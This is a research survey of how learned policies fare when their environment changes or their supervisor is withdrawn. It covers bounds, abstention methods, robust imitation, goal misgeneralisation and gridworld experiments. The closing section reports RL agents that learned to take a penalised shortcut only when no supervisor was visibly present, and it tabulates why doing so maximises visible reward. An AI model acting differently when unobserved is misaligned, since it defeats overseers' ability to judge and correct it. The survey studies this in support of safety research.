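Total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose that in every state, the new environment moves the distribution of the next state by at most δ in this measure. The starting states and rewards stay the same, and each step earns between 0 and 1. If V(π) is the expected return of a policy π, then

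|V_old(π) − V_new(π)| ≤ δT(T − 1)/2

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 and which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove for finite horizons. To see where it comes from, imagine two vans with the same policy and the same starting state, one in each environment. We can match up the chance events so that, as long as the vans are in the same state, each transition separates them with probability at most δ. If they separate at transition t, they can earn different rewards on the remaining T − t steps, and the difference is at most 1 per step. Adding up the possibilities gives

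δ[(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1] = δT(T − 1)/2

In a run of 100 steps with δ = 0.001, the policy loses at most 4.95 of a possible 100 points. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 247.5 points, which is uninformative because it exceeds the total the policy could have earned.

The sum is too large because it includes separations that cannot happen once the vans have parted. Lobel and Parr exclude these and obtain a maximum loss of T − (1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ)/δ. The first figure hardly changes, becoming 4.8 points, but the second drops from 247.5 to about 80. A policy that earned all 100 points before the change would therefore keep at least about 20.

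Lobel and Parr show that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. In their example, a policy earns 1 point at every step forever. In the changed version, it has probability δ at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing and which it cannot leave. As with the policy's own errors, the damage is greatest when nothing can undo it. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) limits the loss at each transition to δ times the range of the value function, which is the gap between the best and worst expected returns for the rest of the run. Recovery helps by narrowing that gap. If a skid never loses the policy more than 5 points in the long run, the total loss over 99 transitions with δ = 0.05 is at most about 25 points.

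These figures are for one policy in two environments. The supervisor's return may change too, and in the worst case it rises while the policy's falls, so regret can grow by up to twice the bound. A policy that trails its supervisor by 3 points on the old road could trail by almost 13 on a new one with δ = 0.001.

Total variation is also a poor measure for smooth physical motion. If a worn tyre makes every turn exactly 1 millimetre wider, the old and new positions never coincide, so δ is 1 even though the van drives almost as before. Control theorists measure the distance between paths instead. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the imitation gap as the greatest distance between the learner's path and the supervisor's during a run. Its bound assumes that the system is contracting under the supervisor's control, meaning that nearby paths draw together, because otherwise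 a gap of a millimetre at the start could grow to metres by the end.

### Importance weighting

A shift may be too large for the simulation lemma and still leave the old data useful. Suppose 2 per cent of the recorded images show a wet road, but 40 per cent of the images in use will. Importance weighting multiplies the training loss on each example x by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Each wet image gets a weight of 20 and each dry one a weight of about 0.61. Among 1,000 images, the 20 wet ones then carry 40 per cent of the total weight, and the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the new conditions. ALICE uses the same kind of weights to correct for the shift a policy causes through its own actions.

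The weighting method assumes covariate shift and helps only in some cases. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that, with plentiful data, these weights are the best choice if the model cannot represent the true relation between input and output. Such a model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights push the errors towards inputs that will be rare in the new environment. If the model can represent the true relation, unweighted training is best.

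Weighting fails when the training data barely cover the inputs met in use. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), consider training inputs that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the inputs in use have a standard deviation of 10. The few training points far from the centre receive enormous weights and largely determine what the model learns. The paper's guarantee requires the average squared weight to be finite. For bell curves, this means the training standard deviation must be more than about 0.71 times the standard deviation in use. In the paper's two-dimensional test, learning succeeded quickly when this ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 the error stayed close to 50 per cent even with 5,000 training points.

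The experimenters knew the exact weights, but in practice people have to estimate them. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the ratio either has a maximum or is known exactly. Long runs make estimation harder because the ratios of successive transitions multiply. If each of 100 recorded transitions is 1.1 times as likely in the new environment, the whole run needs a weight of nearly 14,000.

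A model of the right form can sometimes perform well in a new environment that its training data doesn't cover. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) extends Shimodaira's second result to limited data. It proves that if the model can represent the truth and meets certain regularity conditions, no method beats plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even where the density ratio is infinite. Maximum likelihood's expected error is proportional to Tr(I_new I_old⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of examples and the matrices I_new and I_old measure how much information an input from each environment carries about the model's parameters.

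A straight line through the origin illustrates the formula. If the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the deployment input is always 10, the trace is 300, compared with 1 when nothing shifts. The learner needs 300 times as many examples for the same accuracy, but it learns the right answer at a point it has never seen. This works only because we assumed a line. If the true relation bends beyond 1, the training data contain no evidence of it. Ge and colleagues argue that large networks are expressive enough to make their assumption approximately true. But a network that can represent almost anything can also fit the same data in many ways that differ elsewhere, and their literature review includes a proof that maximum likelihood is suboptimal for one such flexible class.

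### When the record cannot determine the action

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses a non-overlap argument to show that imitation under arbitrary change is an ill-posed problem for a learner that has to act in every state. Suppose two supervisors act identically in every state that occurs in training, but the new environment contains only other states, where one always turns left and the other always turns right. The learner cannot determine which supervisor it is copying, however many training demonstrations it sees. If each wrong turn counts as a loss of 1, a learner that turns left with probability q has an expected loss per step of 1 − q against the first supervisor and q against the second. These add up to 1, so over a run of T steps the learner's expected loss is at least T/2 against one of the two.

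The argument assumes that both supervisors are possible. Someone who knows that the supervisor follows a simple rule, such as steering towards the middle of the road, can rule out one of them. A policy may therefore work without coverage, as Pomerleau's did when the van drove the dirt road in the opposite direction, but the demonstrations alone cannot guarantee that it will.

Even when the recorded states overlap with those in the new environment, a learned policy can fail if the supervisor relied on information missing from the record. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* studies the case where each run has a context that the supervisor saw and the learner will also see, but that the recordings omit. For example, a care robot might learn from recordings to help patients with one injured arm into a jacket. In 80 per cent of the recorded sessions,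 the supervisor began with the left sleeve. If 80 per cent of those patients had injured their left arm, the supervisor may have begun with the injured arm every time. If only 20 per cent had, the supervisor may have always begun with the healthy arm. The robot can see which arm is injured, but it can't tell from the record which rule to copy, and the wrong one could hurt every patient.

The paper proves that such pairs of rules exist whenever the context has no effect on the dynamics and there are at least as many contexts as actions. One rule can then be optimal and the other the worst possible. If the context affects the dynamics but not the reward, imitation becomes feasible as long as every context the policy meets in use also occurs in the data. Any policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is then optimal, since the reward depends only on states and actions.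 For example, if an injury only limited how far an arm could move, the robot would not need to know which patients in the record had it. A learner that receives rewards in the new environment can use the incomplete recordings safely even when the mix of contexts has changed in an unknown way, and the paper gives an algorithm for this case that converges to an optimal policy.

### Policies that know when to stop

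A policy that may abstain does not have to guess. Goel and colleagues allow the dynamics and starting states to change arbitrarily, while the possible states, actions and costs stay the same. The learner receives ordinary demonstrations from the training environment, plus recordings of the same supervisor in the new environment that show the states but not the actions. Dashcam videos from another city, for example, show where good drivers went but not how they moved the wheel.

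The learner must produce a policy and a stopping rule that are together complete and sound. Completeness means that the policy rarely stops in the training environment. Soundness means that it has low regret in the new environment over the steps before it stops. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a policy can be sound by stopping before its first step or complete by never stopping.

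The SeqRejectron algorithm first collects all candidate policies that reproduce every recorded action. It picks one to drive and a few others as validators. At each step, the van stops before acting if any validator would act differently from the driving policy. On a dry road, the candidates mostly agree because they have all learned from similar examples. At the first icy bend, one may brake early while another turns in as usual, which shows that the demonstrations did not determine what to do there.

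If the learner's model can represent the supervisor, then the supervisor's policy is one of the candidates. Using every candidate as a validator would catch every mistake, but the van would stop far too often. A small group of validators is enough. Suppose we draw ten validators and one rival at random from the same distribution over candidates. By symmetry, the chance that the rival disagrees with the driving policy before any validator does is at most one in eleven. Goel and colleagues use the minimax theorem from game theory to extend this reasoning to every possible rival, including the supervisor. The algorithm needs the unlabelled recordings because it selects validators that would have stopped early enough on those runs.

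If the supervisor is deterministic and there are n demonstrations and n unlabelled runs, the stopping rate in training and the regret as a share of the maximum cost of a run both shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The horizon has no separate effect. Even with 1,000 candidate policies, the theorem requires about 24,000 demonstrations and 240,000 unlabelled runs to keep both quantities below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

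The guarantee weakens if the supervisor is not realisable. Let Δ be the probability that even the best candidate departs from the supervisor at any point in a run, measured in the environment where this is more likely. The error then includes a term proportional to √Δ. If the best candidate errs independently on 1 per cent of steps, it departs from the supervisor in 63 per cent of 100-step runs, and the guarantee becomes very weak.

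Soundness also does not cover what happens after the policy stops. Pulling over may be safe on a quiet street but not on a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore analyse a version in which the supervisor takes over and cost is measured across the whole run, though they assume that the supervisor can take over at any moment and at no cost. The theory does not limit how often the policy stops in the new environment, so if the shift is severe, it may stop in nearly every run.

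Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version of the algorithm on five simulated tasks, with 30 demonstrations each and a supervisor trained in both environments. They measured how much of the gap between the plain clone and the supervisor closed when the policy could hand over. With a pendulum 40 per cent heavier than in training, handing over closed 99.8 per cent of the gap, and the policy stopped in only 2.4 per cent of training runs. For a two-legged walker whose motors had lost 60 per cent of their torque, it closed 51 per cent. When the walker instead received a single shove at the start, handing over gained nothing, because the later states resembled those in training and the validators did not trigger a stop in time. Outside the pendulum task, simpler rules based on disagreement among several clones did about as well as the chosen validators, so the tests support stopping on disagreement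 more than they support this way of choosing validators.

### A supervisor on call

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a method that keeps the supervisor available throughout. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the supervisor and a degree of belief in each, and it updates those beliefs whenever the supervisor acts. At every step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the few most credible models assigns to it. Suppose one model brakes with probability 0.9 and carries on with probability 0.1, while another has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.6 and carries on with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the supervisor to choose.

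The method needs no assumptions about the dynamics, and the environment never has to restart. If the road freezes and the models predict different actions, the imitator queries its supervisor more often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over the imitator's whole life is finite, so queries may continue for ever but become increasingly rare. In their toy example, an imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients over 32,768 time steps. It queried about 487 times on average, roughly 4 per cent of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left in 20 repetitions.

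Under their most striking theorem, an event, such as an accident, that would be sufficiently unlikely with the supervisor in charge throughout also stays unlikely with the imitator. But the threshold can be extremely low. Suppose a task has two actions and 100 steps, and the imitator starts with a belief of one half in the correct model. Suppose also that it considers each model whose belief is at least a tenth of the combined belief in that model and all the more credible ones. The bound on an event's probability under the imitator then falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the supervisor is less than about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰. The theorem shows that such a guarantee can exist, but it would not be enough to certify a real car.

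Cohen and colleagues assume that the correct model of the supervisor is among those the imitator considers, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. If all the credible models share a mistake, they agree, and the imitator does not ask the supervisor for help. The designer must also set the threshold for credibility without knowing how much prior probability the correct model should have. The accident theorem also requires that the environment respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the supervisor chose it.

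### Planning for the worst case

A robust decision process replaces the single training environment with a set U of possible environments and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in U of V_P(π)

Suppose one policy earns 95 points on dry roads and 40 on ice, and another earns 80 and 70. If U contains both conditions, the robust choice is the second policy, which earns 15 fewer points on dry roads but is guaranteed at least 70 anywhere in U. This guarantee does not cover conditions outside U, and enlarging U to be safe tends to make the policy more conservative everywhere. Domain randomisation, which engineers use to prepare robots for the real world, also trains on many simulated environments, but it usually aims for a good average instead of a good worst case.

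Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, apply the idea to imitation. Their learner trains in an inaccurate simulator and has recordings of the states a supervisor visited in the real environment. They define U as all environments whose transitions have the form

(1 − β) P_sim(s′∣s, a) + β P_sim(s′∣s, b)

where a is the learner's action, s′ is the next state, and an opponent chooses b to do the most harm. Training for the worst environment in this set is equivalent to training in the simulator against an opponent who seizes the controls with probability β at each step. The learner therefore needs only one simulator. In simulated tests with altered friction or body mass, the resulting policies transferred better than ordinary imitation when β was well chosen, but choosing it took some access to the target environment.

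This set is limited because the opponent can only choose among actions the simulator already offers. If no steering command makes the simulated car slide sideways, no environment in U contains a sideways slide, so the worst case in U is milder than an icy road.

### Learning the reward instead of the actions

A driver who slows down before a bend on a dry road must slow down much earlier on ice to achieve the same goal of staying on the road. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner tries to infer such a goal from demonstrations, in the form of a reward function. It can then work out new actions when the dynamics change.

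Demonstrations from one environment usually fit many reward functions. A reward for leaving a bend in the right lane and a reward for lifting off the accelerator 20 metres before it may lead to identical driving on a dry road, but only the first leads to earlier braking on ice. Rewards can also differ by a term Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a run these terms cancel except at the two ends, so if Φ is zero in every final state, they do not affect which policy is best. But if the reward is learned as a function of the current state and action, the "next state" in each term is the one predicted by the training dynamics. When the dynamics change, the terms no longer cancel, and the learned reward can favour the wrong behaviour.

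Fu and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In theory, the method can recover the reward up to an added constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently linked by the transitions. Outside these conditions, the ambiguity may return. Demonstrations from several environments with different dynamics can reduce it, since the same reward must then fit all of them.

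Even a perfectly recovered reward does not change a policy that has finished training. Viano, Huang and colleagues point out that the learner must train again in the new environment to benefit from the reward. Reward transfer can therefore replace the supervisor's demonstrations there, but the learner still needs to practice in that environment or in an accurate simulator of it.

### Robustness and causal models

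Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that no policy can cope with a wide enough range of changes without some knowledge of how its environment works. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. A shift is an intervention on this network, such as fixing a variable at some value, moving all its values by the same amount, or applying several such changes at random in chosen proportions.

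The theorem assumes that the agent has a good decision rule for every shift of this kind. Anyone who can query those rules can reconstruct the causal network behind the agent's score. If the rules are optimal, the reconstruction is exact for almost all tasks. If they have a small regret, meaning they score slightly below the best possible rules, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to that regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find rules with low regret.

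The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose taking an umbrella gains 1 point if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry. An experimenter tells the agent that the weather will be natural with probability λ and that otherwise it will certainly rain. An optimal agent takes the umbrella as long as the total probability of rain is above one half. If it switches at λ = 0.625, the natural probability of rain must be 0.2, because 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt use such switching points to recover every probability in the network, and from those the arrows. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains the intuition that an agent that keeps its score high under disturbances has to account for the causes of that score, then for the causes of those causes, and so on.

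"Learning a causal model" here means that the model can be extracted from the agent's decisions. This does not show that a network stores anything like a diagram. The theorem depends on a very large set of shifts, so success in a few test conditions is weak evidence of causal knowledge.

The original theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's action affects its score by changing the environment, which rules out ordinary driving. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to such tasks, including sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state. In Richens and Everitt's version, the agent may use a different rule for each shift, as if it knew which one had occurred. A fixed policy gets this information only through its observations. If ice requires different steering but doesn't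 show up on camera, the policy will steer the same way on icy and dry roads, even if training gave it a perfect causal model of both.

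## Simulated experiments that change the environment

A policy can fail after its environment changes even when its observations show the change in full. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent (the figure that the policy controls) had to get past a lake of lava to a goal on a board of at most 10 by 10 cells. As in most experiments of this kind, the supervisor was a program that gave rewards during training. The experimenters then stopped the training, changed the environment and recorded how the policy performed.

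The agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. A run ends after at most 100 steps, so bumping into a wall until time runs out scores −100. The map was always the same during training, but in the test the bridge over the lava was one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps, 20 times each from different random starting points, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow is a refinement of DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the future reward of each action. A2C trains a policy alongside an estimate of how good each state is. On the changed map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. The agents behaved erratically and might run straight at the lava or walk into the same wall for the whole run.

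The training data covered none of the test inputs, even though the change to the map would look tiny to a designer. Each input was a grid of numbers describing every cell, so every test input differed from every training input, and the density ratio was infinite. Training on one map also gave the networks no reason to learn what lava is, because the numbers for the lava cells never varied and the agent's position was enough to determine the best move. When those numbers changed for the first time, the networks' response was probably close to arbitrary.

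Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that could pass the test. One detects the lava and steers around it. The other takes the path farthest from the lava on the training map, so that a small shift in the lava's position does no harm. They present such worlds as minimal checks. An algorithm that fails in one is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated environment, but passing is only weak evidence of safety.

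### How many training environments are enough

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019) varied the number of maps on which agents were trained. Each map was a 5-by-5 grid with one lava cell and one goal. In the harder version, the agent uncovered the map through a 3-by-3 window as it moved. All maps had the same rules and differed only in their starting states. Stepping on lava counted as a catastrophe, and running out of time counted as an acceptable failure. Even after training on 1,000 maps, DQN agents still walked into lava on maps they had not seen before.

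Two additions reduced these catastrophes, including with very few training maps. One averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks. The other was a classifier that learned from the catastrophes in training and blocked any action it rated as dangerous, much as a human overseer might. However, with more than 100 training maps, agents with the classifier solved fewer new maps than plain DQN, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

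Neither averaging nor voting helped much in a simplified version of CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of several sets of levels, with 10 to 200 levels in a set. In CoinRun, the agent lands in the lava several steps after a mistaken jump, whereas on the grid the catastrophe comes one step after the mistake.

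A further experiment tested whether the agent could call a human for help instead. The alarm combined the mean of the five agents' estimates of future reward with their standard deviation, a measure of disagreement. After training on 10 levels, including disagreement improved the prediction of a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less in predicting a catastrophe within ten steps, and less after training on more levels. One step of warning is a weak basis for a handover, because once the agent is in mid-air, neither it nor a human who took over could avoid the lava.

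In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured on a larger scale how much variety agents need in training. Their benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 video games, including CoinRun, for which a program can generate almost unlimited levels. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which improves a policy through small, limited updates.

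Agents trained on few levels scored much higher on those levels than on test levels in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, adding training levels beyond a certain number also raised scores on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others. Larger networks also did better on new levels, while a small network design common in earlier work almost completely failed to train.

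Another test by Cobbe and colleagues shows that a training score can be misleading. They gave the agents the same levels in the same order in every run, and each level became available only after the agent completed the previous one. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels. When the levels came in random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

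These experiments test a fairly mild shift, since the same program generates the training and test levels. Handling even this shift required thousands of examples.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The agents in the lava world lost their competence when the map changed, but agents can also stay competent and pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, against the wall at the right end of the level. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. When the coin was moved to a random reachable spot for the test, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

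The task was specified correctly, and the learner received the true reward throughout training. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The ambiguity that makes inverse reinforcement learning difficult thus arose even though the learner did not have to infer the reward.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of a run τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the run under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the test is low but, on average over its runs,

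p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They calculated both quantities in a small gridworld. A policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7 per cent for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so they had to infer the goal from behaviour in the games.

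An agent that runs through a whole level will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would pass through an invisible coin. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline implies, so the coin may have had some small influence. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. That agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that even this difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The 100,000 training levels provide ample variety by Procgen's standard, but the coin was next to the right-hand wall in all of them.

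When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more such levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. This suggests that training need not cover every coin position, since no training coin had been in the left or middle part of a level.

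Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agent still went to that corner. They then enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer earned full reward.

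In another maze, the agent was rewarded in training for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Nothing in training determines which choice is right, so this is a small practical example of Goel and colleagues' argument about supervisors who agree on every training state.

A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this ratio, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had collected.

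Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Across 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall. An alarm like Kenton and colleagues', which relies on such estimates, would probably not have gone off when the agent ran past the coin.

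*CoinRun* also describes a method that lets an agent keep learning in the changed levels without reward information there. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. The method requires experience of the new levels, so it does not help a policy that has to work the first time it encounters them.

### Imitators under altered gravity

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) changed the rules of movement, which had stayed the same in the games, and gave its learners demonstrations instead of rewards. The experiments varied gravity or body mass for four simulated walking and running figures. They started with a standard adversarial imitator, which practises in the simulator while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's. The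 imitator is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. After practice at a single gravity setting, the imitator did well only near that setting. The workable range was very narrow for Hopper, a one-legged figure, and much wider for Ant, which has four legs.

Chae and colleagues first added demonstrations from experts in other conditions but let the learner practise only under normal ones. This helped, but not enough. Their full method, RIME, provides both expert demonstrations and practice under several conditions. It uses separate discriminators for the experts, and in each state it pushes the policy towards the expert that the policy currently resembles least.

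Chae and colleagues trained RIME with Hopper experts at 50 and 150 per cent of normal gravity, then tested it at intervals of 5 percentage points between those settings. Its return averaged 2,887, with a minimum of 2,332. An adversarial imitator trained on the same two settings, but with a single discriminator for all the data, averaged 1,798, with a minimum of 959. When normal gravity was added as a third training setting, this pooled imitator averaged 2,905, with a minimum of 2,290, so the extra setting improved its results about as much as switching to RIME with two settings. With all three settings, RIME averaged 3,164, with a minimum of 2,316, and a variant whose discriminators share part of their network reached a minimum of 2,764.

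Behaviour cloning averaged only 1,130 on Hopper with two settings and 799 with three, probably because experts at different gravities respond differently to the same posture and the demonstrations do not indicate which gravity applies. But cloning did not always fail. On Ant with altered mass and three training settings, it averaged 4,057, compared with 4,506 for RIME.

RIME's results are good evidence that a policy can perform well under dynamics that fall between those it trained on. In one test, a Hopper policy trained on only the four combinations of light and heavy gravity and mass performed well across the whole range between them, with an average return of 3,043. RIME's averages do not include conditions outside the training range, and the learner needed both an expert and an environment to practise in at every training setting.

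### Rankings that depend on what changes

A method that copes with one kind of change may do badly with another. Wibowo and colleagues sorted published results by the five components of their taxonomy. Some of the results come from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark that tests camera-based policies in altered scenes without further training.

On tasks with a simulated robot hand, the method PIE-G succeeded in about 86 per cent of runs under training conditions. Its success rate fell to 60 per cent after a strong change of colours and to 16 per cent after a strong change of camera view. SGQN started at about 89 per cent but fell further after the colour change, to 32 per cent, than after the camera change, to 51 per cent. VRL3 had the highest training score, about 90 per cent, but never succeeded even after the milder colour change. The training scores are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues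 read them off published graphs, but the differences are too large for this to matter.

Results on one change did not reliably carry over to other changes in the same component either. In simulated driving, weather and road layout both count as starting states, but the method SVEA earned a return of about 90 in training, 98 in mildly changed weather and 3.3 on new road layouts. When RL-ViGen replaced one robot arm with another, all seven methods lost between 75 and 84 per cent of their return, regardless of their strengths in other tests.

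Wibowo and colleagues also draw on Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark that adds random disturbances. A PPO policy for HalfCheetah earned a return of 5,751 without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the return to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. Policies trained with the same level of noise in their rewards earned 6,812 when tested without noise, more than the original policy. That result compares differently trained policies, so it does not show how a finished policy responds to a change.

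To test all five components in one world, Wibowo and colleagues built a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and trained DQN, A2C and PPO in it. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one component and let learning continue. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96 | 81 | 73 |
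| Observation: view displaced by one cell | 44 | 56 | 76 |
| Dynamics: obstacles move | 80 | 59 | 46 |
| Starting states: start on another side | 55 | 72 | 59 |
| Reward: new penalties and prizes | 75 | 63 | 68 |
| Policy implementation: coarser rounding | 87 | 82 | 81 |

The three algorithms' ranking after the view was displaced is the reverse of their ranking with moving obstacles. Some of the other differences are small compared with the variation among the five runs. PPO was still improving when the change came, which explains how it could score higher after the change than before it. All three algorithms did worse after every change than in runs without one.

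Because the rewards continued, these figures mostly measure how well the algorithms relearn. Wibowo and colleagues include one measure taken before any relearning, the difference in success rate between the last episode before the change and the first one after it. However, each success rate is a running average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can move it by at most 0.02. For DQN with a new starting side, the success rate fell by exactly 0.02 on average, so the first episode after the change failed in all five runs. Those five failed episodes are better evidence of what a policy can do without its supervisor than the 150-episode average is.

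### Simple policies and the price of robustness

If policies fail because they fit their training environment too closely, keeping them simple might help. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an algorithm called MI-SARSA, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each cell and action. It replaces the reward r for taking action a in state s with

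r − β[log π(a∣s) − log p(a)]

where p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an agent moves right 40 per cent of the time in general but 80 per cent of the time in one particular cell, moving right there costs it β × log 2, or about 0.69β. A large β therefore favours policies that behave much the same everywhere.

Each agent trained on 20 maps in turn, for 100 episodes per map. In one world the maps differed in the position of holes in a frozen lake, and in the other in the position of monsters near a cliff. Wu and Sims tested 51 values of β, with 50 random starting points per value, and compared the average return in the first 20 episodes on a new map with that in the last 20 on the previous map. Agents with a small β had the largest drop in return at each switch. As β rose, the drop shrank towards zero, but the return that agents eventually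 reached on each map also fell steadily.

Part of this trade-off comes from the way the loss is defined. An agent that drops from 8 points to 3 loses more than one that stays at 2, yet it still scores higher after the switch. Wu and Sims point out that with a very large β the return can rise at a switch, because the agent learns so slowly that it is still improving. The agents also observed only their own position, so they could detect a new hole only by falling into it. The experiment shows that simpler policies are less disturbed by a change, but not that they are the better choice for work without a supervisor.

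Scores taken after a long period of adaptation can hide earlier failures. In *When Experience Helps or Hinders*, Dong, Saint-Germain and daCunha (2026) reduced the turning response of simulated robots halfway through a 30-round training process, without any signal to the robots. One type of system, which followed movement rules written by a language model, failed more often than usual in the rounds after the change but succeeded in almost all of its final tests. There were only three runs, but if the policy had been deployed, those earlier failures would have happened in actual use.

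### What a simulator holds fixed

Researchers can make coins invisible, walls permeable and gravity half as strong only in simulation. These changes allow much firmer conclusions about causes than a drop in the score alone. Unlike a safety driver, the games' reward programs never operated the controls, so ending the training changed nothing in the agent's world. The difference between the agent's scores on old and new levels is therefore due to the new levels.

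The same control limits how far the results apply outside the simulator. Chae and colleagues varied only gravity and mass, though they note that real dynamics depend on many correlated factors, including wear. Kenton and colleagues assume that the simulator has the same dangers, goals and dynamics as the world where the agent will work. In Procgen, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Failure under such favourable conditions reveals a real weakness, but a policy that succeeds has been tested only against changes the experimenters thought to include.

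## Simulated experiments that withdraw the supervisor

In the lava world and CoinRun, agents could not observe whether anyone was still rewarding them. An agent that can observe this may learn to act differently when it is alone. Leike and colleagues tested for this in another gridworld, where a supervisor is visibly present in a random half of the runs. A yellow tile lies on the shortest path to the goal. An agent that steps on it loses 30 points if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the longer path around the tile in every run, so they also keep a true score, hidden from the agent, that always deducts the 30 points.

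As in the lava world, each step costs 1 point and the goal is worth 50. In the version of this grid that Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, used, the long path takes nine steps and earns 41 points. The shortcut earns 47 visible points without the supervisor, but its true score is 17. With the supervisor present half the time, the averages are:

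| Policy | Visible score, supervised | Visible score, alone | Average visible score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long path | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Always the shortcut | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Shortcut only when alone | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

Switching between the two paths earns the most visible reward. Both algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained, A2C and Rainbow, learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

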